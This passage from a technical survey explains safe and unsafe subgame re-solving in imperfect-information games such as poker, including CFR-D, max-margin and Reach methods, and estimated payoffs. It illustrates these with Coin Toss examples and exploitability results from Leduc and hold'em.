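The factor N − 1 comes from a worst case in which all the errors help the opponent at one information set. The solver controls the opponent's total value in the gadget game. It could lower N − 1 of the values from their blueprint levels to the limits that are too low, and let the remaining value rise by the sum of those reductions. In the full game, the opponent would then enter the subgame only through the information set whose value rose.

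Moravčík and colleagues later replaced the worst error multiplied by a count with the sum of the actual errors, and allowed errors in either direction:

$$\text{exp}(\sigma')\le \text{exp}(\sigma)+\sum_I \pi_I\,\bigl|w_I-BV_I(\sigma)\bigr|+\varepsilon_R.$$

If the values and the solution are exact, this reduces to the guarantee in Theorem 1. An error at an information set adds little if chance and the program rarely lead there, because π_I is then small.

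Limits that are too high do different damage from limits that are too low. In Coin Toss, for example, suppose the program has stored a limit of 0.70 for tails instead of 0.50. Guessing heads 85% of the time then qualifies as a solution, and it raises the opponent's average from the blueprint's 0.50 to 0.60. This increase of 0.10 equals the error of 0.20 multiplied by the probability of tails, so the bound is tight in this case.

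If instead the program has stored −0.80 for heads, where the true value is 0, no strategy can satisfy both limits, and the solver may return one that guesses heads 90% of the time. This strategy meets the limit on heads but makes Play worth 0.80 on tails, and the opponent averages 0.65. Limits set too low can therefore also make a program more exploitable.

### Solving a game without storing all of it

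Burch and colleagues also used re-solving to find an equilibrium of a game too large for the computer's memory. Their algorithm, CFR-D (the D stands for decomposition), divides the game into an early part, called the *trunk*, and the subgames that follow. It permanently stores only the trunk strategy and the average counterfactual values at the start of each subgame.

In each round, both players' current trunk strategies fix the probability of every starting position in each subgame. This turns each subgame into an ordinary game, which CFR-D solves separately. It records the counterfactual values at the boundary and discards the subgame's strategy. After solving every subgame, it uses the recorded values to update the regrets in the trunk, as standard CFR would.

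CFR-D solves subgames with fixed probabilities, as unsafe re-solving does, but this does no harm because CFR-D uses only the values and never plays the strategies. The strategies must still be best responses even at information sets that the trunk strategy doesn't currently reach. Otherwise, the boundary values there could be wrong and distort the trunk strategy. CFR meets this requirement automatically, but some other solvers need an extra pass to correct their solutions.

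After T rounds, each player's average regret is at most

$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_{TR}|\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt T}+N_S\,\varepsilon_S,$$

where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I_TR| is the number of information sets in the trunk and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. N_S counts the information sets at the starts of the subgames, and ε_S bounds the error in solving the subgames at each of those sets. More rounds in the trunk shrink the part of the bound that contains T, but only more accurate subgame solutions can reduce the rest.

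When the finished program enters a subgame during play, it has no strategy there, so it must re-solve the subgame using the gadget game, with the stored average values as limits.

Burch calculates the memory saved by splitting limit hold'em just before the fourth shared card. The trunk takes 5.6 GiB and the boundary values take 2.8 GiB. Each of the 142,155 subgames takes 6.9 GiB, but only one has to be in memory at a time. The total is a little over 15 GiB, compared with 262 terabytes for the whole game.

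CFR-D takes more time than CFR. CFR needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring its error below ε, and CFR-D has to solve every subgame to that accuracy in every round of the trunk, so its work grows as 1/ε⁴. Burch and colleagues judged CFR-D too slow for limit hold'em in 2014. When Burch and others later essentially solved limit hold'em, they ran CFR+ on the whole game and used tens of terabytes of storage.

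### Tests in Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em is a small poker game that researchers often use because they can calculate exploitability exactly. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns over one public card, and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The game has 936 information sets.

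Burch and colleagues used the first betting round as the trunk and compared their method with an unsafe one by Ganzfried and Sandholm that also removes dominated strategies. In one test, they started from a nearly perfect equilibrium, calculated the boundary values, deleted the strategy in every subgame and re-solved. In the other, they started from an abstract strategy to see whether re-solving could improve it. All figures below are in chips per hand.

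| Blueprint | Exploitability of blueprint | After safe re-solving | After unsafe re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact equilibrium | Less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Approaches 0 as the solver runs longer | Levels off near 0.080 |
| Abstract strategy | 0.382 | 0.23 to 0.29 | 0.39 |

In the equilibrium test, the exploitability after safe re-solving fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of solver iterations, as the theory of CFR predicts. It never quite returned to the blueprint's level, because any remaining solver error adds to exploitability. The unsafe method had nearly correct beliefs about an opponent in equilibrium, so false beliefs cannot explain the 0.080. The likely cause is ties between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. More computing time did not help the unsafe method. The safe method was only about 0.1% slower.

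The abstract strategy came from a version of Leduc in which a player holding a Jack can't tell whether the public card is a Queen or a King, and a player holding a King can't tell whether it is a Jack or a Queen. These players still know exactly how strong their hand is against a random one. But as Burch explains, the player with the Jack can't judge how likely the opponent is to hold a Queen, and therefore can't judge how often a bluff will work. Re-solving restored the missing distinctions in the second betting round.

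Safe re-solving cut exploitability to 0.33 after only 200 iterations. After 2,000, exploitability fluctuated between 0.23 and 0.29, a reduction of 24% to 40%. Burch's explanation for the fluctuation is that, as in Coin Toss, the limits rule out a worse strategy, but nothing in the gadget game favours the solutions that reduce exploitability most. The unsafe method ended up almost exactly as exploitable as the blueprint, which Burch and colleagues call a coincidence. They write that in other situations the method can be less exploitable than the blueprint or much more exploitable.

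The improvement from 0.382 was measured on one abstraction of a very small game, using one of that abstraction's several equilibria. These equilibria differ in how exploitable they are in full Leduc. The equilibrium test is stronger evidence for the method because the theory predicted that the safe method's error would vanish and how quickly it would do so.

Burch and colleagues also played the re-solved strategies against the original abstract strategy, the blueprint. The unsafe method did slightly better, winning about 0.032 chips per hand compared with 0.028 for the safe method. Unsafe re-solving assumes that the opponent follows the blueprint, which was true in these matches.

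## How can a program improve on its blueprint without losing the guarantee?

The resolving gadget keeps the program from doing worse than its blueprint, but does not favour strategies that do better. *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016) writes the problem as a linear program that maximises the constant 0, with the limits as constraints, so every strategy within the limits, including the blueprint, counts as equally good. *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games* (Moravcik, Schmid, Ha and colleagues, 2016) replaces the constant with a quantity the solver can improve.

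### Maximising the smallest margin

The *margin* of a re-solved strategy σ′ at one of the opponent's starting information sets I is how far it lowers the opponent's best-response value there:

$$M_I(\sigma')=BV_I(\sigma)-BV_I(\sigma').$$

Re-solving is safe if no margin is negative. *Max-margin solving* goes further and makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

$$\max_{\sigma'}\;\min_I\; M_I(\sigma').$$

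The blueprint's margins are all 0, so a strategy that maximises the smallest margin can't have any margin below 0, and the method is safe. Kubíček and colleagues point out that every max-margin solution also solves the resolving gadget. The linear program needs only one extra variable, m, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as slack in the constraints. The solver maximises m while keeping BV_I(σ′) + m at or below BV_I(σ) for every I.

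The smallest margin matters because the opponent chooses which hands to bring into the subgame. Suppose a best response to the new strategy enters the subgame through information set I, and let π_I again be the probability that chance and the program lead there. Ha proves that

$$\text{exp}(\sigma)-\text{exp}(\sigma')\;\ge\;\pi_I\,\min_{J}M_J(\sigma').$$

The proof works backwards to the start of the game, like the proof of Theorem 1, but carries the improvement along as well.

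In Coin Toss, where the limits are 0 on heads and 0.50 on tails, and h and t are again the probabilities that the program guesses each side, the margins are

$$M_{\text{heads}}=2h-1,\qquad M_{\text{tails}}=2t-\tfrac12.$$

Any probability of forfeiting could be used to raise one of the margins instead, so the program stops forfeiting and t is 1 − h. Guessing heads more often raises the first margin and lowers the second, so the smaller margin is largest when they are equal, at h = 5/8. Both margins are then 0.25. The opponent sells heads for 0.50 and plays tails for 0.25, which averages 0.375. Exploitability has fallen by 0.125, exactly the 1/2 × 0.25 that Ha's bound guarantees.

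CFR is often faster than linear programming for large subgames, so Moravcik and colleagues also devised a gadget game for max-margin solving. The opponent, not chance, picks the starting information set, and chance then picks a position within it, weighted as before. The opponent can no longer stop. Instead, the gadget subtracts the old value BV_I(σ) from every payoff that follows I, so each starting set is worth 0 against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, this gives the opponent the following payoffs.

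| Opponent's choice | Program guesses heads | Program guesses tails | Program forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with heads (0 subtracted) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start with tails (0.50 subtracted) | 0.50 | −1.50 | 0.50 |

After the subtraction, the opponent's value for each starting set is the negative of that set's margin. The opponent picks the set with the smallest margin, so the program can do well only by raising that margin. The solution is again to guess heads 5/8 of the time, and the game is worth −0.25 to the opponent.

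Ha measured margins in no-limit hold'em, starting from an improved version of Nyx, which had finished second in one of the no-limit events at the 2014 computer poker competition. Ha re-solved about 2,000 subgames with each of three methods, starting at the last betting round and running 10,000 iterations of CFR+. The smallest margin averaged 101 mbb/h for max-margin solving, 9 for the resolving gadget and −519 for unsafe re-solving. The gap between the first two figures shows how much improvement the resolving gadget can miss. The negative margin for unsafe re-solving is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the unsafe strategies were more exploitable than the blueprint. In Coin Toss, for example, the optimal strategy has a margin of −0.50 on heads but zero exploitability.

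Max-margin solving can also leave mistakes uncorrected. Kubíček and colleagues construct a game in which the opponent has two starting information sets, and the blueprint already holds the opponent to the lowest possible value at one of them. The margin there cannot exceed 0, so the smallest margin cannot exceed 0 either, however much the program improves its play at the other set. The blueprint's exploitability is 4/9 because of a mistake that matters only at that other set. Both the blueprint and an exact equilibrium solve the max-margin gadget, so the solver may return either.

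### Using what the opponent has given up

If the program guesses heads with probability 5/8, Play is worth −0.25 to an opponent with heads. Pushing that value below 0.50 gains the program nothing, because the opponent can sell for 0.50 instead. Guessing heads so often also makes Play more valuable to an opponent with tails, who does play. Max-margin solving does not account for this because it evaluates only what happens after Play.

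Brown and Sandholm's *Reach subgame solving* also takes into account what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. Suppose that on the way to the subgame the opponent took action a′ at information set I′, and that another action there was worth more against the blueprint. The difference is a *gift*:

$$g(I',a')=BV_{I'}(\sigma)-BV_{I'}(\sigma,a'),$$

where the last term is the value of taking a′ and playing as well as possible afterwards. In Coin Toss, an opponent who plays heads gives up 0.50 − 0 = 0.50. One who plays tails gives up nothing, since Play was already the better action.

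The program can let the opponent's value at a starting set rise by the size of the gift without increasing its exploitability. Until the rise exceeds the gift, the opponent still does at least as well with the better action it passed over, so its value at I′ stays the same. Brown and Sandholm therefore add up the gifts along the path to a starting set I and use the *reach margin*

$$M^{r}_I(\sigma')=M_I(\sigma')+\sum_{I'\cdot a'\,\sqsubset\, I} g(I',a'),$$

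where the sum runs over the opponent's earlier decisions on the way to I. In the resolving gadget, the gifts are added to the opponent's payoff for stopping, which Brown and Sandholm call the *alternative payoff*. In the max-margin gadget, they are added to the amount that the gadget subtracts. The resulting methods are Reach-Resolve and Reach-Maxmargin.

In Coin Toss, suppose Sell ends the game. The alternative payoff on heads rises from 0 to 0.50, and on tails stays at 0.50. The reach margins are then 2h − ½ and 2t − ½, which are equal when the program guesses each side half the time. Play is then worth 0 to the opponent on both sides, so the opponent sells heads, plays tails and averages 0.25. The program concedes less than the 0.375 it would under max-margin solving, but optimal play would concede 0.

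The remaining loss comes from the max-margin objective. Both reach margins are 0.50, but the one on heads doesn't help the program, because the opponent sells heads anyway. The optimal strategy has reach margins of 0 on heads and 1 on tails, so max-margin solving excludes it because its smaller margin is 0, below 0.50. Reach-Resolve only requires both reach margins to be non-negative, which allows any guess between 25% and 75% heads. That range includes the optimum, which the ordinary resolving gadget excluded. It also includes strategies that concede 0.50, and the blueprint is still a solution.

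### Why several subgames cannot each use the whole gift

A program re-solves only the subgame it reaches, but its opponent's expected payoff depends on how the program would re-solve every subgame that could be reached. If the program uses the whole gift in each subgame, the total increase in that payoff may be larger than the gift.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which a public chance event after Play leads to one of two identical subgames with equal probability. In both subgames, the blueprint guesses heads half the time and tails half the time, so Play is worth 0 to the opponent whichever side the coin shows. Selling is still worth 0.50 with heads and −0.50 with tails, so an opponent who chooses Play with heads gives the program a gift of 0.50.

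Suppose the program re-solves only the first subgame. Play leads there half the time, so the opponent's value on heads in that subgame can rise by 1 before Play as a whole becomes worth more than 0.50. The program can therefore always guess tails there and keep the blueprint in the second subgame. The value of Play is then

$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12\ \text{ on heads},\qquad \tfrac12\cdot(-1)+\tfrac12\cdot 0=-\tfrac12\ \text{ on tails},$$

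which is optimal. But if the program applies the same reasoning to the second subgame, it always guesses tails in both. Play on heads is then worth 1, twice what the opponent can get by selling, and the program has used the gift twice.

With these payoffs, the opponent's overall average happens to be 0.25 before and after, because its gain on heads equals its loss on tails. With other payoffs, the two would not cancel. For example, if selling tails were worth 0 instead of −0.50, the opponent's average would rise from 0.25 against the blueprint to 0.50 after the program had used the gift twice.

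To be safe, the increases have to fit within the gift when weighted by how often each subgame follows. If p_S is the probability that chance and the program lead from the opponent's action to subgame S, and δ_S is the increase allowed there, the condition is

$$\sum_S p_S\,\delta_S\le g.$$

In the example, the condition is met by allowing one subgame an increase of 1 and the other 0, or by allowing each 0.50. Brown and Sandholm use the second kind of division, allowing every subgame an increase equal to the gift. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that all divisions are equally safe but some are more useful than others. Giving the whole gift to the least likely subgame would be almost the same as not using Reach.

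In poker, dividing gifts equally among subgames is very cautious. After the first betting round of hold'em, the three shared cards can lead to 1,755 strategically different subgames. Many of these don't use their share of a gift, while others could use much more. Brown and Sandholm tried multiplying the gifts by various factors in a two-round version of hold'em. Exploitability was lowest with a factor of about 1,000, far above the safe value of 1. With a factor of 100,000, the program was more exploitable than with max-margin solving, which uses no gifts. A large factor can reduce exploitability when few subgames use their gifts, but the program loses its guarantee, and there is no theoretical rule for how large the factor should be.

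### Gifts that may disappear

A gift depends on the value of an action the opponent didn't take, and re-solving can change that value too. In the original version of Coin Toss, Sell leads to a subgame of its own. Suppose that re-solving it would lower the value of selling heads from 0.50 to 0.25. A program that re-solves after Play still uses the blueprint's value for Sell, so it may allow Play to be worth 0.50 on heads. The opponent then gets 0.50 by choosing Play on heads, which it could also have got against the blueprint. The program is therefore still safe, but it has lost the improvement it would have made after Sell.

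To prevent this, Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift:

$$\lfloor g(I',a')\rfloor=\max_{a\,\in\,A_z(I')\,\cup\,\{a'\}}BV_{I'}(\sigma,a)\;-\;BV_{I'}(\sigma,a').$$

A_z(I′) contains the actions at I′ that immediately end the game, such as folding in poker. Re-solving cannot change their values. If an opponent calls a bet when calling is worth −130 chips against the blueprint and folding is worth −100, the program can safely assume a gift of 30. If the better action was a raise that leads to another subgame, the formula excludes it. The bound is therefore 0 in the original Coin Toss, where Reach-Maxmargin guesses heads with probability 5/8, as max-margin solving does. Reach-Maxmargin guesses heads with probability 1/2 only when Sell ends the game.

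With this bound, the program can add up its improvements from different subgames. Let σ⁻ˢ be the strategy that re-solves every subgame except S, and σ′ the one that re-solves S as well. If a best response to σ′ enters S through information set I, then

$$\text{exp}(\sigma')\le \text{exp}(\sigma^{-S})-\pi_I\,M^{r}_I(\sigma').$$

When Sell ends the game, the right-hand side is 0.50 − ½ × 0.50 = 0.25, the amount Reach-Maxmargin concedes. The program could use larger gifts and still be at least as safe as the blueprint, as long as it divided them among subgames and did not exceed the blueprint's difference in value. It would lose only the guarantee that every positive margin on the opponent's path adds a further improvement.

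### Estimating equilibrium values

All of these methods start from what the opponent could earn against the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, its values can prevent the program from reaching the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, neither max-margin solving nor the resolving gadget can improve on the always-rock blueprint.

Brown and Sandholm therefore consider replacing the blueprint's values. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing only its play in the subgames. If the program knew the opponent's best-response values against σ* at the start of each subgame, it could use them as alternative payoffs. Theorem 1, applied with σ* in place of the blueprint, implies that every solution would be at least as good as σ*. The program could do this without knowing σ* itself.

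With these values, the only solution in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. In Coin Toss, the values are 0.50 on heads and −0.50 on tails. The program must therefore guess heads at least 25% of the time and tails at least 75%, which leaves only the optimal strategy. The table compares the methods when Sell ends the game. For the two methods with a range of solutions, it omits solutions that forfeit.

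| Method | Alternative payoff on heads | Alternative payoff on tails | Program guesses heads | Opponent's best-response average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving gadget | 0 | 0.50 | 50% to 75% | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Max-margin | 0 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.375 |
| Reach-Resolve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% to 75% | 0 to 0.50 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Exact equilibrium values, either gadget | 0.50 | −0.50 | 25% | 0 |

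In a large game the program can only estimate these values, but an abstraction may estimate them well even when its strategies are poor. In two-round hold'em, Brown and Sandholm found that with perfect play one side wins about 37 mbb/h. They then solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. Against best responses, its two strategies did 75 and 58 mbb/h worse than perfect play. Yet the game value computed from the abstraction was 35 mbb/h, an error of only about 2. That value is a single average over the whole game, whereas re-solving needs a separate value for every hand the opponent might hold when a subgame begins. The errors for individual hands may be much larger, since they can cancel in the average.

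To estimate those values, Brown and Sandholm calculate the opponent's best response to the blueprint within the abstraction. An unrestricted best response would also exploit mistakes that the abstraction caused and re-solving is about to correct, so its value would be too high. Kubicek and colleagues use a neural network's estimate of what the opponent gets when both players follow the blueprint. They acknowledge that in theory they should use the best-response value, but cite earlier work in which the estimate did better because it was less conservative. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, take a similar approach in Obscuro, their program for a form of chess with hidden pieces. Obscuro calculates both alternative payoffs and gifts from the two players' current strategies, because best-response values can be unstable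 when a strategy is still inaccurate late in the game.

A program that uses estimates is no longer certain to do at least as well as its blueprint. Brown and Sandholm prove a different bound for max-margin solving. If every alternative payoff is within Δ of the true value against σ*, and the players' actions are all public, then

$$\text{exp}(\sigma')\le\text{exp}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta.$$

The error counts twice because the estimated alternative payoffs can be too low at some starting sets and too high at others. The opponent's value against σ* exceeds an alternative payoff by at most Δ, so the smallest margin of σ* is at least −Δ. The solution's smallest margin must be at least as good, so the opponent's value against the solution also exceeds an alternative payoff by at most Δ. That payoff may itself be up to Δ too high. The opponent's value at each starting set is therefore at most 2Δ above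 its value against σ*, and averaging back to the start of the game cannot increase the difference.

In Coin Toss, suppose the program estimates the alternative payoffs as 0.30 on heads and −0.30 on tails, which is 0.20 too low on heads and 0.20 too high on tails. With max-margin solving, it then guesses heads 35% of the time and concedes 0.10, well below the bound of 0.40. If both estimates were 0.20 too low, the program would still find the optimal strategy. Changing every alternative payoff by the same amount changes all the margins equally, so only the differences between the errors matter in max-margin solving.

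The bound compares the program with σ*, not with the blueprint. If the blueprint already guessed heads 25% of the time, re-solving with the first pair of estimates would raise its exploitability from 0 to 0.10. Brown and Sandholm mention that a program could combine estimates with the original resolving limits as extra constraints. With the poor blueprint in Coin Toss, those limits require guessing heads at least 50% of the time, so even perfect estimates could only reduce the opponent's average to 0.25. If the constraints included the gift on heads, the program could reach the optimal strategy without giving up safety.

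### Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates

Estimated limits may be impossible to satisfy together, but max-margin solving and the resolving gadget both treat them as exact. Zhang and Sandholm explain that when they can't all be met, max-margin solving optimizes against an opponent who enters with whichever hand exceeds its limit by the most, while the resolving gadget optimizes, roughly, against one who enters equally often with every hand that exceeds its limit.

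Brown and Sandholm give an example of the harm this can do. The opponent has two starting information sets, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One strategy for the program lowers these values to 0.99 and 9.99. Another raises the first to 1.01 but cuts the second to 0. The methods described so far choose the first strategy, because the other lets one value exceed its limit by 0.01. But if the estimates could be off by much more than 0.01, it makes little sense to give up a reduction of 10 to stay within that limit.

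With *distributional alternative payoffs*, the gadget draws each payoff for stopping from a probability distribution around the estimate. The opponent sees the amount drawn before deciding whether to stop, and the program does not. If v is the opponent's value for entering at set I and X is the random payoff for stopping, the opponent gets the larger of the two, so the program has to keep down

$$\sum_I \pi_I\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X_I,\,v_I)\right].$$

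Suppose the two sets in the example are equally likely and both payoffs have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent then averages 5.89 against the first strategy and 5.70 against the second, so the solver chooses the second. With fixed payoffs, the averages would be 5.50 and 5.505, and the solver would choose the first. As the distributions narrow, the method approaches the resolving gadget, except that it still maximises the smallest margin if all margins are positive. As they widen, it approaches maximising the sum of all margins, positive or negative.

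The opponent could need a different decision for every amount drawn, which would make the gadget infinitely large. However, the amount affects only whether the opponent stops. The opponent enters whenever X_I ≤ v_I, so a solver can use the ordinary resolving gadget and have the opponent enter with probability P(X_I ≤ v_I), recalculated on each iteration. Brown and Sandholm prove that this gives the program an equilibrium strategy for the infinite game. Their experiments used a smoother rule for entering, which performed better.

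They centred each distribution on the blueprint value plus any gifts. The standard deviation was the difference between the blueprint value and the exact best-response value in the full game, which can be computed only in small enough games. They call this a heuristic because the right distribution depends on the actual errors in the estimates.

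## If unsafe re-solving often scores well, why not use it?

Poker programs were re-solving endgames unsafely years before Burch and colleagues published the first safe method, and the practice made at least some of them stronger. Unsafe re-solving is simple to run, and it sets no limits based on the blueprint, so it can correct mistakes that a gadget game might have to preserve. In most measurements, it has left the program less exploitable than the resolving gadget or max-margin solving has.

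### Early use in poker

Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, describe a program for limit hold'em, later known as GS2. Before play, it solved a simplified version of the first three betting rounds, with 15 classes of hand in the first round, 225 in the second and 900 in the third. This took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory. The program then used only the strategies for the first two rounds. When the fourth shared card appeared, it calculated both players' ranges by Bayes' rule from those strategies and the betting so far, and solved the last two rounds afresh, usually in under a minute. It could handle only 10 classes of hand in the third round and 100 in the fourth, but it chose them to suit the cards on the table. Gilpin and Sandholm's 2006 program, GS1, had already solved the last two rounds during play.

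In 2015, Ganzfried and Sandholm brought the method to no-limit hold'em, but only for the final betting round. Each player can hold any of 1,081 hands there. Earlier programs had treated the two players' hands as independent, although the players can't hold the same card. Ganzfried and Sandholm found a fast way to compute the probability of every pair of hands. They then grouped hands by their chance of beating the opponent's estimated range, rather than a random hand, and solved the resulting game exactly by linear programming.

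Re-solving also let the program correct errors in the pot size, because the endgame solver starts from the actual pot and stacks. Suppose the pot is 5,000, both players have 17,500 left, and the opponent bets 10,000, an amount missing from the abstraction. The program might treat this as a bet of 5,000. If it calls, it will calculate that the pot is 15,000 and each player has 12,500 left, when the true figures are 25,000 and 7,500. A bluff is much less likely to work with the true figures, because the opponent gets better odds to call.

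Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their program with and without endgame solving against the two strongest programs from the 2013 computer competition. Endgame solving improved the program's result by 87 ± 50 mbb/h against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 mbb/h against Slumbot (95% margins of error). These figures cover only hands in which both versions reached the final round, about a third of those dealt. The versions also differed in that the one without endgame solving always took its most probable action in that round, while the other randomised.

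The no-limit poker program Claudico re-solved the final round. Doug Polk, a professional who played against it, called the endgame solver its strongest part, according to *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (2016). But neither a win rate nor a professional's opinion can rule out a failure like the one in Coin Toss, which appears only against an opponent who adapts.

### Exploitability in larger games

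In 2017, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability directly in shortened versions of no-limit hold'em. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third. Their blueprints treated every hand separately until the last of these rounds, then grouped hands into buckets, which re-solving removed. A full strategy takes up 4 gigabytes in the large version of flop hold'em and 1.1 gigabytes in the small version. The table gives exploitability in mbb/h for four of the nine blueprints they tested.

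| Method | Small flop, 30,000 buckets | Large flop, 2,000 buckets | Large flop, 30,000 buckets | Turn, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 9.13 | 165.2 | 41.41 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 0.55 | 38.22 | 396.8 | 79.34 |
| Resolving gadget | 5.41 | 101.7 | 23.11 | 251.8 |
| Max-margin | 4.34 | 77.89 | 19.50 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 4.15 | 72.22 | 18.80 | 233.5 |
| Estimated values | 2.42 | 41.93 | 30.09 | 76.44 |
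| Estimates, gifts and distributional payoffs | 2.26 | 38.52 | 9.84 | 72.59 |
| The same, with gifts scaled up | 1.73 | 37.22 | 8.78 | 70.68 |

With eight of the nine blueprints, unsafe re-solving removed between 77% and 94% of the exploitability. The resolving gadget never removed more than 52%. In turn hold'em with 20,000 buckets, the unsafe strategy was less than a third as exploitable as the one from the resolving gadget. These eight results favor unsafe re-solving over the resolving gadget.

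Unsafe re-solving can fail badly. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, it raised exploitability from 41.41 to 396.8, more than half of what a player loses by folding every hand, while Reach-Maxmargin lowered it to 18.80. The risk was not obvious from the inputs, since unsafe re-solving was the best method of all in the small version of the game with the same number of buckets. Brown and Sandholm describe the bad result as an example of the method's variability and don't trace its cause.

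The methods in the last three rows also do well, but they don't guarantee that the program will do no worse than its blueprint. The most elaborate version, with scaled gifts, beat unsafe re-solving on seven of the nine blueprints, often narrowly, and never produced a disaster. That is good evidence for using it, though from only nine cases. Brown and Sandholm's bound on the harm from wrong estimates applies to max-margin solving, whereas these tests added the estimates to the resolving gadget.

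### Why the quality of the blueprint matters

Unsafe re-solving uses only the two players' ranges at the start of the subgame and ignores how the program's blueprint plays inside it, so a blueprint that plays the subgame terribly may still lead to a good solution. Safe methods must stay within limits set by the values that the bad strategy produced. If the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, these limits force the program to keep playing rock. Unsafe re-solving with CFR, given the correct range of equal thirds, would return equal thirds, if only because CFR starts from equal probabilities and every action ties.

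Brown and Sandholm's tests probably favored unsafe re-solving in this respect. Their blueprints merged no hands before the subgame, so the ranges came from the most detailed part of the strategy, and the solver replaced the bucketed part. In turn hold'em, even the finest abstraction put about 2,800 hands in each bucket on average, so the solver had a lot to correct.

When the blueprint is strong, safe re-solving becomes the better method. Apart from solver error, its exploitability can't exceed the blueprint's, so it goes to zero as the blueprint approaches equilibrium. Unsafe re-solving has no such limit. Near equilibrium, many of the program's actions have almost equal value against the opponent's range, and the solver may choose badly among them. In the 2014 Leduc tests, unsafe re-solving turned a nearly perfect blueprint into a strategy with an exploitability of 0.080 chips per hand.

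This tendency does not reliably predict individual results. Unsafe re-solving removed the largest share of exploitability from the strongest of the nine blueprints, which had an exploitability of 9.13.

One remedy is to charge the solver for moving away from the blueprint. In their work on reinforcement learning, Kubicek and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the new strategy and a fixed reference strategy, here the blueprint. If a whole game is solved this way, with ε the exploitability of the blueprint, R the largest payoff and η the weight of the penalty, the exploitability of the result is at most

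$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

When ε is 0, the bound is 0 and the solver returns the blueprint. In rock-paper-scissors, the penalty breaks the tie in favour of playing each move a third of the time. But the bound grows quickly. With R and η both 1 and a blueprint exploitability of 0.01, the bound is 0.21. If the program solves only a subgame with assumed ranges, the bound covers exploitability within that subgame, not in the full game. Kubicek and colleagues expect a strong blueprint to change little in practice, but acknowledge that exploitability can exceed the bound in the worst case.

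### Choosing among the safe strategies

Kubíček and colleagues keep the gadget game but change which of its equilibria the program uses. A gadget game can have infinitely many equilibria, and some are much less exploitable than others in the full game, as in Coin Toss.

Their example is a version of matching pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails. The program then either names a side, winning 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, or forfeits and loses 1. In equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, so the opponent loses 0.50 on average. The program's blueprint instead forfeits half the time and names heads the other half. Against this blueprint, the opponent gets 0 on average by choosing heads and 0.50 by choosing tails, and these values become the limits.

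| Program's strategy | Opponent's value on heads (limit 0) | Opponent's value on tails (limit 0.50) | Exploitability | Solves resolving gadget? | Solves max-margin gadget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Always heads | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Heads 75%, tails 25% | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Heads 50%, tails 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | Yes | No |

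The program has no reason to forfeit, since naming either side is better whatever the opponent chose. Yet the blueprint, which forfeits, still solves the resolving gadget. If the opponent stops at the gadget instead of entering the subgame, forfeiting inside the subgame doesn't lower the program's payoff. In the full game, the opponent can't stop and must always enter the subgame.

Game theorists have long dealt with this kind of problem by assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. If every branch has a small chance of occurring, a strategy must respond sensibly in all of them. Many refinements of this kind assume mistakes at every decision, which can make them numerically unstable. Kubíček and colleagues assume them only at the choices that the gadget adds for the opponent. There, the opponent must take each action a with probability at least ε·p(a), where p is a chosen *prior*, a set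 of positive probabilities for the actions. A *gadget game sequential equilibrium* is an equilibrium that remains as ε shrinks to zero.

In the resolving gadget, this adds a second objective to the limits. Let p_I be the prior weight on entering through the opponent's starting set I, and π_I the probability that chance and the program lead there. For small enough ε, the program solves

$$\min_{\sigma'}\;\sum_I \pi_I\,p_I\,BV_I(\sigma')\quad\text{subject to}\quad BV_I(\sigma')\le BV_I(\sigma)\ \text{for every } I.$$

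Kubíček and colleagues propose setting p_I in proportion to how often the opponent's blueprint plays towards I. The sum is then the quantity that unsafe re-solving minimises, so the program minimises that same quantity within the safe limits.

In the matching-pennies example, any positive prior rules out the blueprint, because replacing a forfeit with either side lowers the sum. But the prior may not produce the best mixture. If it puts more than half its weight on heads, the program always names heads, which has an exploitability of 0.50. If the prior is even, every strategy that never forfeits gives the same sum.

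Coin Toss shows how much the result depends on the prior. The poor blueprint puts 60% of the weight on heads, so the program guesses heads as often as the limits allow, which is 75% of the time. This strategy concedes 0.50, which is no better than the blueprint and worse than the 0.375 that max-margin solving concedes. If the prior had put less than half its weight on heads, the program would have guessed each side equally often and conceded only 0.25.

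Kubíček and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of a gadget game, some refined equilibrium is at least as good for the program at every starting set. Restricting the program to these refined equilibria therefore need not exclude anything useful, but the theorem doesn't identify the prior needed to find the right one.

### Changes to the solvers

The linear program needs a change only in its objective. The usual version maximises f·v, where v lists the values the program can guarantee at the opponent's information sets and f picks out those where the gadget game begins. The new version maximises

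$$(f+\varepsilon p)\cdot v,$$

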